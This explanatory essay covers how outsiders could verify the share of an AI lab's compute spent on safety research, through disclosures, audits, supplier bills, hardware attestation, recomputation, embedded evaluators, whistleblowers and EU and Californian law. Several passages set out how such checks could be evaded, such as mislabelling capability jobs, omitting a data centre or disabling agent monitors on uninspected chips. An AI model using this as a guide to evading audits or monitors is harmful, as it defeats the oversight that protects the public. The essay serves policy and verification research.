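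Dean and Larsen also expect the disclosures to prompt a lot of checking inside the company, because the chief executive and the board will want to be sure they aren't lying. But executives could still deceive the public, or staff could deceive the executives. The figures could also become less accurate without any deliberate lie, if a lab has a target to meet and people get used to labelling borderline jobs as safety work. Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to state explicitly that the lab isn't mislabelling capability work or using compute outside the company for it. Someone would then have to vouch for a specific claim, which makes gradual mislabelling less likely.

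### What an auditor has to establish

The last step of the scheme is an outside audit. Lifland says the auditor has to confirm that the compute they can see was used as the lab claims, and that the lab is not using any other compute. A lab could pass the first check and fail the second if its log were labelled correctly but left out a data centre.

Lifland thinks nearly all proposals for slowing AI development need both checks, including those that don't mention compute. For instance, a lab that promises to monitor all its internal agents could still switch the monitors off on chips that nobody inspects. If a lab promises not to use its newest model for research until some months after training, an auditor has to make sure that no machine is running that model early. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

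How much an auditor can conclude depends on their time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. The lowest covers a review of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest requires continuous checks that would withstand deliberate deception. An auditor who spends a week with a lab's log could reasonably report that the totals add up and that the sampled jobs match their labels. But they would need an audit close to the highest level to report that the lab isn't hiding capability work anywhere.

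Dean and Larsen argue that their basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give labs strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. In the blog version, they say that they published quickly because the matter is urgent, and that they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

### Six per cent of what

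Dean and Larsen's summary gives the 6% without saying what it is a percentage of. Since the aim of their proposal is to limit capability research, the most natural reading is that capability work amounting to 6% of the lab's compute could escape the count. Other readings are possible, and they have very different implications for a safety share. The table applies four of them to the invented lab, which reports that 4% of its compute goes to safety:

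| If the error is 6% of | Compute in doubt, as a share of the total | Lowest possible true safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6% | 0% |
| Research compute | 4.1% | 0% |
| Capability research | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Reported safety research | 0.2% | 3.8% |

The safety share is a useful number only under the last reading, which is also the least likely. A lab that wanted to cheat would move work out of the capability category, which is so large that even a small fraction of it is as big as the whole safety programme.

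An error of 6% of all compute would be tolerable for the ceiling on capability research that Dean and Larsen propose, because most of the slowdown in progress would remain. A lab that reported using 20% of its compute for capability research might really be using 26%. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour unchanged, cutting capability research from 66% of compute to 20% would slow progress to 58% of its former pace, and cutting it to 26% would slow progress to 66% of that pace.

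The same error matters more when a safety floor is low. A lab that reported using 25% of its computing power for safety would be using at least 19%, but one that reported 5% might be using none. The AI Futures Project's August plan would begin with a floor of about 5%, so it is fortunate that auditors under that plan would check whether research was published rather than what the computing power was used for.

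Anthropic's measured safety share was also small, at about 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026. If an audit of that figure could be off by 6 percentage points in either direction, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 12%. The audit could rule out a safety share of a quarter, but it couldn't confirm that safety got any compute. The error would probably be smaller in practice, because Dean and Larsen's estimate assumes strong pressure to cheat, and Anthropic had no minimum share to meet. An auditor could also check the few largest safety projects one by one, which might verify most of the 6%.

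### Records from suppliers and chips

An auditor can't tell from a lab's own log what the lab left out, so they need a total from another source. Labs rent many of their chips, and the rental companies' bills could help provide that total. A lab with a million chips has 336 million GPU-hours to account for over two weeks. If its log adds up to 316 million, the auditor has to find the other 20 million, or 6%. If the lab says those chips were idle, power readings would help test the claim, because a busy chip draws much more electricity than an idle one.

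The suppliers aren't always independent of the labs. Google rents chips to Anthropic, but it also competes with Anthropic and has invested in it. Google DeepMind gets its chips from its parent company, so an auditor would need the parent's records as well. Even an independent supplier usually doesn't know what a customer used its chips for, only how many it used and when. One supplier's bills also don't cover work that another company does for the lab on different chips, which is one of the gaps that worry Dean and Larsen most.

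Hardware attestation can provide some of the missing evidence. A protected part of a computer signs a record of the program it has loaded, and an outsider can compare that record with an approved copy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tried this with Google in 2026. AVERI wanted to test Gemini on questions that Google couldn't see, and Google didn't want to reveal the model's weights. Both sides approved the code in advance. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a sealed environment on Google's machines, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither side published a safety score for Gemini.

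A similar arrangement could prove that a block of GPU-hours ran code that an auditor had approved as safety research, without exposing the code to competitors. It would work best for long, stable jobs, because researchers rewrite their experiments constantly and an auditor could hardly approve every version. The lab also owns or controls the machines that sign the records. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists among its open questions how attestation could withstand someone with physical access to the hardware. Its other open questions include how to detect large training runs that a lab hasn't reported, and how to account for compute when training has several stages, such as generating artificial data and copying one model into another.

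More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at the workshop in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). One was recomputation, in which an auditor reruns part of a job with the code and data in the log and checks that the result matches. This can take fairly little compute because the auditor needs to rerun only a sample. If 6% of the logged compute had gone to some other job, rerunning 50 short stretches chosen at random would catch at least one false entry about 95% of the time. But if the lab logged a capability experiment with its true code and labelled it as safety, the experiment would pass, because recomputation doesn't test the purpose of a job.

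Much of the research on these tools concerns treaties between countries. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe verification as a way for one party to become more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could probably verify rules about AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme it describes, countries would put special-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a separate centre, checked by both sides, where they could run computations without exposing private data. In the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system that could be added to existing data centres and invites experts to point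 out its mistakes.

None of this is available to an auditor yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, wrote on 1 December that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". He says he is not an expert, but the papers above also describe plans and prototypes rather than working systems. A domestic audit of safety compute could start without these tools, because an auditor with legal powers can enter the building, demand documents and question staff, which a rival country can't easily do.

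### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the lab

People who work inside a lab can read a project's plans, hear why managers approved it, and see who uses the results, none of which a meter records. This access is the main attraction of embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit in September 2026.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It says they will verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as those it published that month, including the share of compute that goes to safety. An evaluator with that access could read the code of the jobs counted in the 6% and decide whether each one belonged there.

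As of early December, no evaluator appears to have published a check of how a lab used its computing power. METR's autumn study of Anthropic examined how much AI had sped up the company's research, and Anthropic's redactions to it show that an outsider may see evidence but be unable to share it. The share of computing power used for safety might be easier to publish. An evaluator could confirm, for example, that it was between 5% and 7% of research compute without describing any experiments, although labs may regard even the total as commercially sensitive.

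Outside reviewers can also disagree with the lab in public. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, which is some evidence of independence. But the lab still decides whom to invite and how long they stay, so an evaluator who wants to return has a reason to be tactful.

The resources OpenAI lists for its outside evaluators do not include compute records, so they do not help evaluators check its 20% promise from 2023. OpenAI could change this by adding its quarterly compute budgets and a job log to the list.

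A lab's employees know much of what an evaluator would need to find out. The AI Futures Project suggests that if a government were willing to impose harsh penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a lab divides its computing power. The group would still prefer auditors with the same access as privileged employees.

The strength of this check depends on how many people know and how safe they feel. If 30 employees knew that their lab was filing capability work as safety, and each had a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be

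1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

If fear of losing a job or shares cut each person's chance of speaking out to 0.5%, the result would fall to 14%. That figure is generous because it treats each decision as independent, while the same threat would silence many people at once. OpenAI's old exit agreements were such a threat, because they put departing critics' equity at risk.

An auditor who interviews everyone on a team gives each person some protection, but the interviews also need to include people who know how the computing power was divided. The researchers on the Superalignment team knew that they were short of chips, but only someone who managed the clusters or the compute budget could have said what fraction of the total they received. A whistleblower can expose a large deception in an interview but is less likely to report a small error, since few people would risk a career over whether safety got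 4% or 6%.

### What the law requires

European and Californian law both address compute for safety, but neither sets a minimum amount. The closest provision is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter commits a company's management to overseeing the resources of the people responsible for severe risks, including computing power, staff, money and information. These resources must be "appropriate" to the risks, a standard that a lab could claim to meet whether it gave safety 2% or 20% of its compute.

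The AI Act itself requires developers to document the compute they used to train each general-purpose model, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see the record. This gives a total for one model that excludes the experiments that led to it and the safety research done alongside it. Under the code, someone in the company should also give management assurance that its handling of risk is adequate. An internal audit team could do this and examine logging and access controls as part of the job. But it would report to the company's leaders, so the public would learn only what they chose to release.

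California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law doesn't require them to reserve compute for safety or to hire an outside auditor to check how they use it, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they are carrying out their framework. Dean and Larsen therefore suggest that labs put their compute disclosures in the framework as a first step. A lab could face a penalty for publishing a false figure for safety's share of compute in its framework, but not necessarily for making a false claim in a blog post.

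The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal work every 45 minutes in early 2026. A lab could also drop an awkward figure from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Mowshowitz relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who says that Anthropic's compliance framework is separate from and weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on the internal use of its models.

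SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, but it was not written with compute budgets in mind. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. An engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster may not qualify, even though they would be well placed to notice a misleading log.

Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as a company's financial reports or a regulation with stronger penalties. Financial reports would suit a lab that sells shares to the public, because investors can sue over false statements and accountants already test how a company divides its costs. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't list safety separately, so accountants have no safety figure to test yet. The Frontier Act now before Congress would introduce yearly audits, but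 only of compliance with its own rules, which don't cover the share of computing power that goes to safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden a good deal of state law. If Congress passed something similar, labs might no longer have to keep the frameworks where Dean and Larsen want the first disclosures to appear.
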